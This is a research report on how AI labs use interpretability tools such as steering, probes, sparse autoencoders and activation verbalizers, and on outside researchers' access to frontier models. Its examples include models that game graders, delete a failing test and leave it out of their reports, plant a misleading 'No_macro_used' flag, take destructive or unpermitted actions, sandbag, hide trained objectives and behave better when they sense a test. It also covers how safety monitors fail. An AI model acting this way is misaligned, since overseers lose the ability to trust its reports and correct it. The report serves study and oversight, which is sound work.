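The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories anticipated this problem and asked companies to treat embedded assessment as an addition to wider access for independent researchers. Transluce says it will keep supporting efforts to provide that access. An embedded team could help inexpensively by accepting proposed tests from outsiders, running the best ones itself and publishing the results that OpenAI allows.

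## Which outside methods the labs use on their own models

Goodfire will test outside tools on models in training at OpenAI, but the labs' reports already show which methods they use. The most detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. In about 30 pages on the model's internals, Anthropic uses five tools: SAE features, emotion vectors, persona vectors, steering, and activation verbalizers, which describe activations in plain English.

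Outsiders contributed to most of these methods, but labs seldom adopted a finished method that an outsider had posted. Steering developed through academic papers and a forum post, and one of its inventors later joined Anthropic. Persona vectors came out of Anthropic's fellowship. The activation probe, the main method Google DeepMind has disclosed using on Gemini, is an academic technique about ten years old.

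### Activation steering, from GPT-2 to Claude

In a May 2023 LessWrong post, Alex Turner, Monte MacDiarmid and three co-authors described a way to steer GPT-2 XL that needed no training and only one pair of words. They ran the model on "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then added five times the difference to the model's activations while it continued the sentence "I hate you because", and the continuation became affectionate.

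Others had tried similar methods. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a language model produce a chosen sentence, but they had to run a separate search for each sentence. In June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard used steering to raise the score of a version of Meta's LLaMA on a standard truthfulness test from 32.5% to 65.1%. That December, Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts, so that the peculiarities of any one pair mostly cancelled out. Turner and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic were co-authors.

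Anthropic now uses averaged vectors of this kind to measure how much Claude's good behaviour in safety tests depends on recognising the tests. During its 2025 audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind recount that when Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of test awareness, misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what developers or users want) rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than complex methods.

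For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic built three vectors from matched prompts. They represented recognising a test, noticing that someone is monitoring the output, and behaving differently when unobserved. Anthropic subtracted a vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 equals the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. This was roughly the highest strength that didn't make the output strange. Subtracting even an irrelevant vector might change the model's behaviour, so Anthropic also tried vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

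Steering Mythos Preview to suppress its test awareness made it mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Ordinary audits therefore seem to have made Mythos Preview look slightly safer than it was, at least when users asked for harmful help. The steering did not remove test awareness completely, so the real gap could be larger.

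### Probes on Claude and Gemini

Probes are older than steering. Barez and colleagues trace their rise to academic studies, mostly from 2015 to 2019, of whether a network's activations contain information such as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence. Their appeal to a company is their price. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant:

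score = w · h + b

On a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B, this takes 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model itself does around 70 billion. Running a second large model on every conversation would take far more computation.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when models with planted backdoors were about to behave dangerously. MacDiarmid, who had moved to Anthropic after the GPT-2 work, led that project. *Monitoring concepts*, a list of recent research on probes, includes a 2025 Anthropic study on reusing a model's internals to reduce the compute that monitoring needs. Its first author, Hoagy Cunningham, had also been first author of the outside paper on SAEs. The list also includes work by the UK's AI Security Institute and by researchers outside the labs, on topics such as deception and persuasion.

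The clearest evidence that a lab uses probes on a public product is Google DeepMind's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (January 2026). János Kramár, Josh Engels and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google uses to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. They tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that those trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

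Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens at 1 and all others at 0, and a prompt has 50 harmful tokens. If the prompt is 500 tokens long, the average score is 0.1. If somebody hides the same request in 50,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to 0.001. Taking the highest score instead gives 1 both times but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores 1 by chance, a harmless prompt of 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance of setting off the alarm. As a compromise, one design the team tested averages the scores within a short window, moves the window along the prompt and keeps the highest average.

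No probe design worked well in every setting without varied training data. A two-stage system, in which a probe screens every request and a language model examines the uncertain ones, gave the best results for the compute it used. The basic technique came from academia, and Google worked internally to make it reliable on Gemini's traffic. An outsider could have found the long-prompt problem on an open model but would have had trouble checking which kinds of prompt matter in practice.

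Some of the evidence for plain probes also came from outside the labs. In February 2025, Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, then at MIT, and their coauthors found that probes built on SAE features didn't consistently beat ordinary ones. DeepMind reported its own negative results the following month. Engels later joined DeepMind, and Kantamneni joined Anthropic, where he became a lead author of the work on activation verbalizers.

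### SAE features and persona vectors in Mythos Preview

Anthropic hasn't abandoned SAEs for auditing. It trained one on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview and used it to search for trouble while the model was still in training:

1. Anthropic chose concepts to watch for, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). It used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for each.
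2. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest strength in each transcript.
3. It flagged a transcript if that strength fell in the top 1% of a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and helped discard the dull ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception.
5. Staff read the most worrying groups.

The fourth step is important because each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts by design. If Anthropic monitored 50 features and they fired independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one.

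In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the task's scoring criteria and found them. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired as it searched. In another, a faulty task required the model to delete files but provided no tool for deleting them, so the model emptied them instead. This solved the task, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model did it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

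Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, but says it never used feature strengths directly as a training signal. Avoiding direct training on feature strengths makes the model less likely to learn to evade the SAE, though repeated fixes could still teach it to do so to some extent.

In the audit, Anthropic also studied why early versions of the model took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. It took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue them many times under different kinds of steering. One of the clearest results came from persona vectors, the fellows' method for representing character traits. Strengthening "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions.

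Emotion vectors gave a more surprising result. Anthropic makes these vectors by comparing activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were also more active shortly before a destructive step. Anthropic suggests that positive vectors encourage the model to act immediately, while negative ones encourage it to stop and think. The data fit this explanation, but they can be explained without assuming that the model feels anything.

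Steering with SAE features also showed that their labels can mislead. In one session, the model had no credentials for a task and tried to extract some from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Turning it down stopped the search because the model no longer considered searching. Turning it up also stopped the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks such features represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. A monitor therefore can't use the label alone to predict whether the model will act or refuse.

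OpenAI has published a similar use of SAEs, but on a research model with known misbehaviour. OpenAI collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer. It ranked the features by the difference:

difference for feature i = contribution to bad answers − contribution to good answers

To interpret the top 100 features in one of its own models, which it did not offer to the public, OpenAI compared each feature's direction with the model's vocabulary. It credits this method to nostalgebraist's 2020 forum post on the logit lens. The closest words included "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". OpenAI then used steering to measure whether each feature caused bad answers.

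### How Anthropic measured unspoken test awareness

An activation verbalizer is a copy of a language model trained to describe one activation at a time. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had called its version an "activation oracle". It changed the name to distinguish the tool from the Activation Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which learn from questions with known answers. A month after the Mythos Preview card, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described an approach that needs no such answers. It pairs the verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor:

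activation h → description in words → rebuilt activation ĥ

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has less information and the error tends to rise. The two models learn together through reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a small error. This process does not reward descriptions for being readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative during training in three Claude models. AI investigators using the method also beat baselines at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

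Anthropic used its verbalizer to look for test awareness in automated audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model through invented scenarios. It first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. For each of the model's turns, graders then checked two things. They looked for any mention of a test in the model's answer or written reasoning, and they read the verbalizer's description of a single activation, at the colon that introduces the model's turn. Claude models often store information there about the answer they are about to give. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, breaks them down as follows:

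| What Anthropic found in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of test awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Signs in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Signs in the text only | 0.8% |
| Signs in both | 0.3% |

The activations showed clear signs in 6.8% of turns in total, and the text did in 1.1%, so someone who read only the model's output would have missed most of them. In one case, the model was playing a shopping assistant instructed to slip sponsored products into cooking advice. The model wrote as if the situation were real, while the verbalizer's output described a test of "advertising integrity".

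In the table, the verbalizer clearly flagged only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test (0.3 out of 1.1). One likely reason is that it read a single activation from before the answer began, so it would miss a model that recognised the test halfway through answering. If it as often misses tests that the model recognises but doesn't mention, the true figure is well above 6.5%.

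False alarms would inflate the figure. To check for them, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from its staff's ordinary coding sessions and found signs of test awareness in seven, or 0.3%. This is reassuring, but coding sessions rarely involve suicidal users or people trying to buy enriched uranium, as some of the audits did. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes conversations. It also built a simple probe for test awareness, but the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The measurements are good evidence that Mythos Preview is sometimes aware of being tested without saying so, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

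Like Activation Oracles, verbalizers can appear to discover information that is already in the text. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, though the model never wrote about grading. But the task's instructions told the model where most of its reward would come from, so the verbalizer may partly have been repeating the prompt. SAE features showed signs of rule-breaking but none of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that its SAE was too small to have a feature for graders.

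A more convincing case involved a task that banned macros, which are small built-in programs. The model used one anyway and added a variable with no function, called "No_macro_used" and set to true. The verbalizer described the variable as a signal to whoever might check the work. The variable itself is strong evidence for that interpretation, and the instructions, as Anthropic describes them, didn't mention a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether these internal signs influenced what the model did.

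Later models show similar patterns. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internals indicate that, while carrying out some destructive actions, it is aware they are transgressive. Anthropic also reports that the model has significant awareness of tests and grading, which it does not always verbalize.

### Tracing each method to its source

The table applies the four degrees of adoption to these methods: citing, reimplementing, building on, and using on a lab's own models.

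| Method | Use on a lab's own models | Origin | Degree reached | Evidence of an outside contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview | Academic papers and a forum post, 2022 to 2023 | 4 | Fairly strong: shared authors and the same technique, but no citation in the Mythos Preview methods list |
| Persona vectors | Study of destructive actions by Mythos Preview | Anthropic fellowship | 4 | Strong: Anthropic links to the fellows' paper as its method |
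| Linear probes | Detecting misuse of Gemini | Academic research | 4 | Strong for the basic technique; DeepMind did the later engineering |
| SAE features | Monitoring and auditing Mythos Preview | Anthropic and outside groups in parallel | 4 for the method | Weak: either side could have supplied what Anthropic uses |
| Activation verbalizers | Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Anthropic, following a joint project | 1, possibly 3 | Moderate: shared authors, but Anthropic stresses how the methods differ |
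| Emotion vectors | Study of destructive actions by Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Not applicable | None found, though the recipe resembles earlier steering work |
| Logit lens | Interpreting features in an OpenAI research model | Forum post, 2020 | 4, but not on a public model | Strong: OpenAI cites the post |
| R-lens | None found | Forum post, 2026 | 3 | Strong: explicit credit from Anthropic |

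Activation verbalizers are the hardest to classify. The same three Anthropic employees ran the Claude experiments for Activation Oracles and share first authorship of the paper on natural language autoencoders. They must have learned something from the joint project, but Anthropic may already have been working on its own version. The Mythos Preview card cites Activation Oracles to explain a change of name, which is evidence of the first degree only.

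Citations can overstate or understate influence, so they are a poor guide to it. In that card's list of methods, Anthropic footnotes only the Activation Oracles paper, and does so to distinguish its own method. It cites nobody for steering or SAEs. Researchers tend to stop crediting a technique once it becomes standard, so the most successful outside ideas can be the least cited. Hiring also makes outside ideas harder to trace. Christina Lu, who led the Assistant Axis work as a fellow, has since co-written the natural language autoencoder paper, which lists Anthropic as its only affiliation.

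Most of the rows concern Anthropic because it publishes the most about its models' internals. OpenAI and Google may use many of the same methods without describing them, and Anthropic may leave out methods that failed or that would help people evade its monitoring. The R-lens appeared after the Mythos Preview card, so its absence from that card isn't evidence against the method.

### What the labs now want from interpretability

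Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards practical safety work, which affects the outside research they are likely to use. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues now measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety problem, and have called on researchers in industry and academia who share their goals to do the same. They also advocate "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when these fail.

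Anthropic's announcement came a year later, on 3 December 2026. DeepMind had changed course after disappointing results with SAEs, but Lindsey's reasons have more to do with what Anthropic now needs from interpretability. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

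Anthropic warns that its verbalizer, which describes a model's activations in words, can invent details, so tests of verbalizers are valuable. Anthropic treats a description as solid evidence only when the same concept keeps coming up. Outsiders can look for better safeguards because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and verbalizers trained for open models. A researcher could hide a known fact in an open model's activations, remove every trace of it from the text, and measure how often the verbalizer reports the fact or something false. Earlier critics of Activation Oracles did similar work with public models.

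Monitors that need little compute and keep working on unfamiliar inputs are useful to both labs, as are ways of condensing long transcripts, such as the fellows' turn-averaged SAEs. Anthropic's team explains in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* that features it finds in one worrying transcript can serve as probes for other transcripts.

Tracing behaviour back to training data may be the best opportunity for outside researchers. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the same model before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, the model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often, but deceived and took destructive actions slightly less often. Anthropic couldn't explain these changes through particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. Searching the training data for telltale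 phrases and commands worked better in some cases. A method that found the responsible examples without relying on matching words would meet one of Anthropic's stated needs. Outsiders could develop one using models with public training data, such as Ai2's.

Either lab is less likely to be interested in a new kind of SAE that reconstructs activations slightly more accurately, or in a complete account of how a small model performs a simple task, unless the work also helps with a practical problem. But better SAEs could still be useful, since Anthropic's SAE seems to have missed the concept of a grader altogether.

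Some researchers think the shift toward practical work is a mistake. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that pragmatic projects take on the extra work of studying internals but have to compete with simpler methods that ignore them. It says the projects that survive are those that score well, even if they explain little. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example of work that fails by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the verbalizer can make things up.

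The results from Mythos Preview support some of this criticism. In one session, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and used it, choosing a margin of error that wouldn't look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written out the plan in its reasoning, where an ordinary monitor could have read it. But a text-only method can't detect test awareness that the model never writes down. Outside work on internals most deserves a lab's attention in cases like these, where the text looks innocent and there is some independent way to check the tool's results.

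## What outside researchers still cannot see

Anthropic's staff could read Claude Mythos Preview's activations, which let them estimate how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Nobody outside the company could have made that estimate or can check it. Outside researchers still lack most of the access they would need to study a Claude, GPT or Gemini model in this way, although a few have had some of it for short periods under contract.

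### The closed items, one by one

| Closed item | Outsiders known to have had it, or to be getting it, and their terms | Nearest open substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None found for a current flagship model | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma models |
| Activations | Goodfire is to study them at OpenAI, which removes confidential details before publication | Any of these models, on a researcher's own hardware or, for some, through NDIF |
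| Gradients | None found | The same |
| Feature dictionaries | Beta testers were to steer some of Claude's features in 2024; Anthropic could withdraw access at any time | Gemma Scope 2 and Goodfire's SAEs for Llama |
| Training checkpoints | METR can sample from those of one OpenAI training run; Apollo Research can test selected ones | Olmo 3 and Pythia |
| Training data | Apollo, for a four-month assessment at OpenAI | Ai2's open datasets |
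| Versions with fewer safeguards | METR, for tests of GPT-5.6 Sol; vetted US organisations, for Claude Mythos 5.1 | Base versions of open models, from before safety training |
| Unreleased models | Assessors at OpenAI; testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for less than a week | None |

Weights matter most because anyone who has them can calculate activations and gradients for any text and train a dictionary. But the weights don't show what the model learned from or what it was like earlier in training, so outsiders would struggle to explain where Claude's behaviour came from even if Anthropic published its weights.

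Gradients get less attention than activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists them among the tools for finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Outside researchers would also need gradients to fit a J-lens to Claude.

A lab can loosen a model's restrictions in two ways. It can relax the filters around the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as the public Fable 5.1, with more permissive safeguards for vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Or the lab can provide a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse requests. A helpful-only version would be more useful for interpretability, because comparing its activations with the ordinary model's would show what safety training had changed. Charnock and colleagues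 note that a malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

Outside researchers who are allowed inside a lab may still not get access to the most relevant model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI. Three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

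No public case turned up of an outsider reading the activations of a Gemini model.

### The auditing game

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much an investigator loses without this access. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 biases in this scoring, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit the biases even when this didn't help the user, and further training taught it to keep this secret.

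Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using behavioural tests, SAEs and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

One failure is weak evidence. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the API team. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

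AI agents can help separate the value of seeing a model's internals from that of seeing its training data because, unlike people, they can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the model's hidden objective 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. One agent used the interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with a test. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training documents by meaning were both key to winning. This suggests that internals and data each help, but Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so their success rates may be too high.

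### What the open replication adds

Outsiders can now examine a similar model themselves. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made one from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained it on the same documents about reward-model biases.
2. They generated several answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the two that exploited the most biases to the two that exploited the fewest.
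3. They had Claude try to make the model confess, then trained it to prefer answers that concealed the objective.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, but the model learned to exploit those more too, so it had picked up a general aim and not just a list of habits. After the third stage, it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

Two indirect approaches sometimes led the original model to reveal something about the biases. It did so in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a passage about a strangely behaving assistant. Both rates were close to zero for the Llama replication. How much an outsider can learn by conversation alone therefore depends partly on how a model learned to hide its objective, which the outsider may not know.

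Goodfire's public SAE for Llama revealed something that the conversations did not. One of its features fired when the model used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also fired on the training documents that described these biases. This is encouraging because Goodfire had trained the SAE on the ordinary Llama model, whereas the original auditing game used one trained on the documents as well. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they did not test whether an investigator who didn't know would have noticed the feature.

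The release includes a checkpoint from each stage. A follow-up study, *When are concealment features learned*, compares the checkpoints to find out when certain features linked to concealment appeared. An earlier analysis had found 43 such features.

Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that an investigator will use it well. Anthropic's *AuditBench* tested an AI investigator on a set of altered open models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and the investigator did best without tools for examining internals. The paper's possible reasons include that agents may underuse a tool, struggle to separate signal from noise, or fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.

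### How much access an audit needs

The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own auditing game to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless given a password, and another team tried ten ways of detecting the sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that black-box methods had very little success because the models imitated weaker ones so closely. Probes did better until the first team caused false alarms by giving the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

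Fine-tuning a sandbagging model (one that deliberately underperforms) on a single example from the test restored its full performance every time. Fine-tuning also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Outside testers of private models often lack the access that fine-tuning requires.

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically. They trained probes for three auditing tasks and varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it had, and its size.

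| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger probes; internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting when a developer passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Internals; the answer alone was no better than guessing |
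| Detecting lies | Four open language models | The hidden layer nearest the output; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

The scores for the last two tasks are the probability that a probe ranks a random dishonest answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For lies, probes with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers averaged 0.90. Probes with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts averaged 0.92, so adding the layer helped slightly more than using thirty times as much data. Probes with one layer and 3,000 transcripts averaged 0.98.

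This seems to favour a compromise in which labs share one layer and keep the rest private. But even with full access and the most data, the probes scored only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on. For some unfamiliar kinds, more access made the probes worse. An auditor therefore can't rely on access alone to catch a new form of deception.

The tasks are also narrower than much interpretability research. Goyal and colleagues gave each probe a definition of what to look for and labelled examples of it. The teams in the auditing game had neither, and had to discover what was wrong before they could measure it. Sharing one layer may be enough to run a known test but not to explore a model.

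### Labs' reasons for secrecy, and possible remedies

For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and identified seven security risks, including stolen models, stolen passwords, and access that continues after an evaluation has ended. They want to make outside evaluation easier, though Google, a developer that might be expected to stress these risks, supported the project.

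Labs mainly worry about theft of weights, copying by competitors, misuse and engineering cost. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce these risks:

- **Secure enclaves.** An isolated part of a computer runs the researcher's code on the model, without showing either side the other's secrets.
- **On-site rooms.** Researchers work at the lab, on its machines and under supervision.
- **Restricted endpoints.** The lab steers the model or runs a probe on its own servers and returns only the resulting text or scores.

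All three should make it hard to steal the weights, since none gives the researcher a copy. A rough calculation shows how much protection an endpoint could offer. For each layer, Goyal and colleagues' lie detector used a summary of only 256 numbers per reply, or 512 bytes at two bytes each. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 gigabytes. Even if a thief could somehow fill every returned byte with stolen weights, copying them all would take:

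140,000,000,000 ÷ 512 ≈ 273 million replies

A lab could notice this and stop it long before it finished. The danger of theft is therefore a good reason to refuse downloads or unrestricted code, but a poor reason to refuse a probe score.

Copying is harder to prevent because competitors can learn from far less than the weights. They can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic reports that people do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. An enclave or endpoint can limit what data leaves the lab, but people who work on site remember what they saw. As Charnock and colleagues point out, an evaluator who works for several labs might pass on knowledge without meaning to. Confidentiality agreements help, but it is hard to prove that someone broke one by using what they learned in a later job.

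Training data creates the sharpest conflict because it was among the most useful resources in the auditing game but is also part of the training recipe that competitors want. A lab could run outsiders' searches on its own servers and return only a few matching passages, so that they could test hypotheses about the data without seeing all of it. The lab might also have to remove personal information.

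Misuse is mainly a concern with helpful-only models and with steering that could weaken refusals. An enclave could increase the risk, because hiding the researcher's work from the lab also hides any misuse. On-site supervision deals with it better. An endpoint can be safe if it offers only harmless operations, such as reading a probe or suppressing test awareness, and if the lab applies its normal filters to the text it returns.

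Charnock and colleagues accept that safeguards take staff time and that few staff may have the right experience. They suggest common standards to shorten negotiations, and one person at each lab to coordinate evaluations. They add that enclaves need to become more efficient for large computations, and that existing ones require all parties to be online at once. On-site work avoids much of the engineering because visitors can use the lab's own tools. Tlaie and Farrell considered it the best format in 2025, but not yet feasible. OpenAI's pilot has since shown it is possible for a few organisations.

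The work required is a weaker excuse for not giving outside researchers a tool when a lab has already built it. Anthropic has built steering for its own tests of Claude, so to let outsiders use it, the company would mainly have to add accounts, logging and limits on use. That still takes work, but much less than building the tool from scratch.

Researchers who use restricted endpoints also have to trust that the lab ran the right model on the right input. Goyal and colleagues' second task imitates deception about this, and their probes detected it more easily as they were given more layers. If a lab returns only a score, outsiders have little to check it with. An on-site assessor could confirm that the endpoint does what the lab claims, while everyone else uses it remotely.

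### Access parity and the EU Code

Labs could also settle what to share by starting from what they use themselves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, makes three demands on behalf of outside evaluators:

1. They should get at least the model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safety measures, and activations.
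2. If a lab uses steering to make a model less aware of tests, they should be able to do the same.
3. They should get the equivalent of any other access on which the lab's own evaluations relied, unless the lab can show that it is unnecessary or that something else works as well.

Apollo bases its case on models that behave differently when they suspect a test. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo removed such suspicions from the written reasoning of the company's o3 model, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding suspicions lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API user could not have edited the reasoning, so could not have measured this effect. Apollo also wants access to activations, because editing the text does not help when a model recognises a test without writing that down.

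The third demand gives regulators a simple standard to apply, because a lab can hardly call a method impossible after describing it in a system card. But parity alone would require nothing from a lab that did no interpretability, and it might tempt other labs to disclose less about their methods. The first demand guards against this by setting a minimum. All three demands are for evaluators, so they would not help an independent researcher who wanted to try a new lens on Claude.

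The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, partly supports Apollo's position. It says that adequate access for a lab's in-house evaluators includes a model's written reasoning and, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and token scores. Adequate access also includes the model versions with the fewest safety measures, though the Code tells companies to take security into account.

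The Code is vaguer about outsiders. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. Apollo Research wants governments to define the state of the art more strictly, for instance through guidelines on the Code. The argument for a stricter definition has become stronger since Anthropic began using steering and activations in its own audits, because white-box testing of a frontier model is already happening.

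### How far open-weight models can stand in

While they wait for such access, researchers use open models, which have worked well for developing methods. Sparse autoencoders and steering were used on small models before they were applied to Claude. Using the circuit tracer, researchers also found in Gemma the same intermediate step that Anthropic had reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Specific findings carry over to other models less reliably. The J-lens replication on Qwen failed on rhyme and arithmetic, and questions that had worked on the original auditing-game model did not work on the Llama copy. In each case, outsiders couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model, its training or their own experiment, because they couldn't rerun the original experiment.

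The same problem held up work on reward hacking. Anthropic had found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* was an attempt to find out why. The researchers had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training, and didn't know whether the result was true of other models. They had to rebuild the experiment with open models before they could investigate the cause.

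Open models can differ a lot from one another. When Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors used only the text of a reply, they scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only one of the four models on which deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing layers. If open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters vary this much, researchers can't assume that a much larger private model will resemble any of them.

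Researchers cannot answer some questions about a private model by studying a different one. For example, has safety training removed a deceptive tendency from Claude, or taught Claude to hide it? Which examples led a GPT model to cheat? How often does the current Gemini recognise a test without mentioning it? Researchers can use open models to build and check the tools needed, but somebody still has to run those tools on the private model.

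A lab could narrow the gap by releasing a small model trained with the same methods and data mixture as its flagship. Outsiders could then study the effects of that training, although they would miss anything that appears only in larger models. The lab would also have to disclose some details of the training for outsiders to learn much from the comparison.

### Safeguards that block research

Outsiders also use private models as research assistants, to write code and run experiments. In *Third-party model access*, Nardo (2026) uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what lab staff and outsiders can use. One such gap became public in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on helping people develop AI.

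The system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) mentions requests about pretraining pipelines, distributed training and chip design. When Fable detected such a request, it still answered, but Anthropic had made the answer less useful and didn't tell the user. Anthropic said this would avoid helping people who were willing to break its rules against building competing models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

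That is 300 requests in every million, but they wouldn't have been spread evenly. Most people never ask about pretraining, while a researcher who trains small models might ask every day. The secrecy was especially harmful for research because, if Fable wrote faulty code for training an SAE, the user couldn't tell whether the idea was bad, the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

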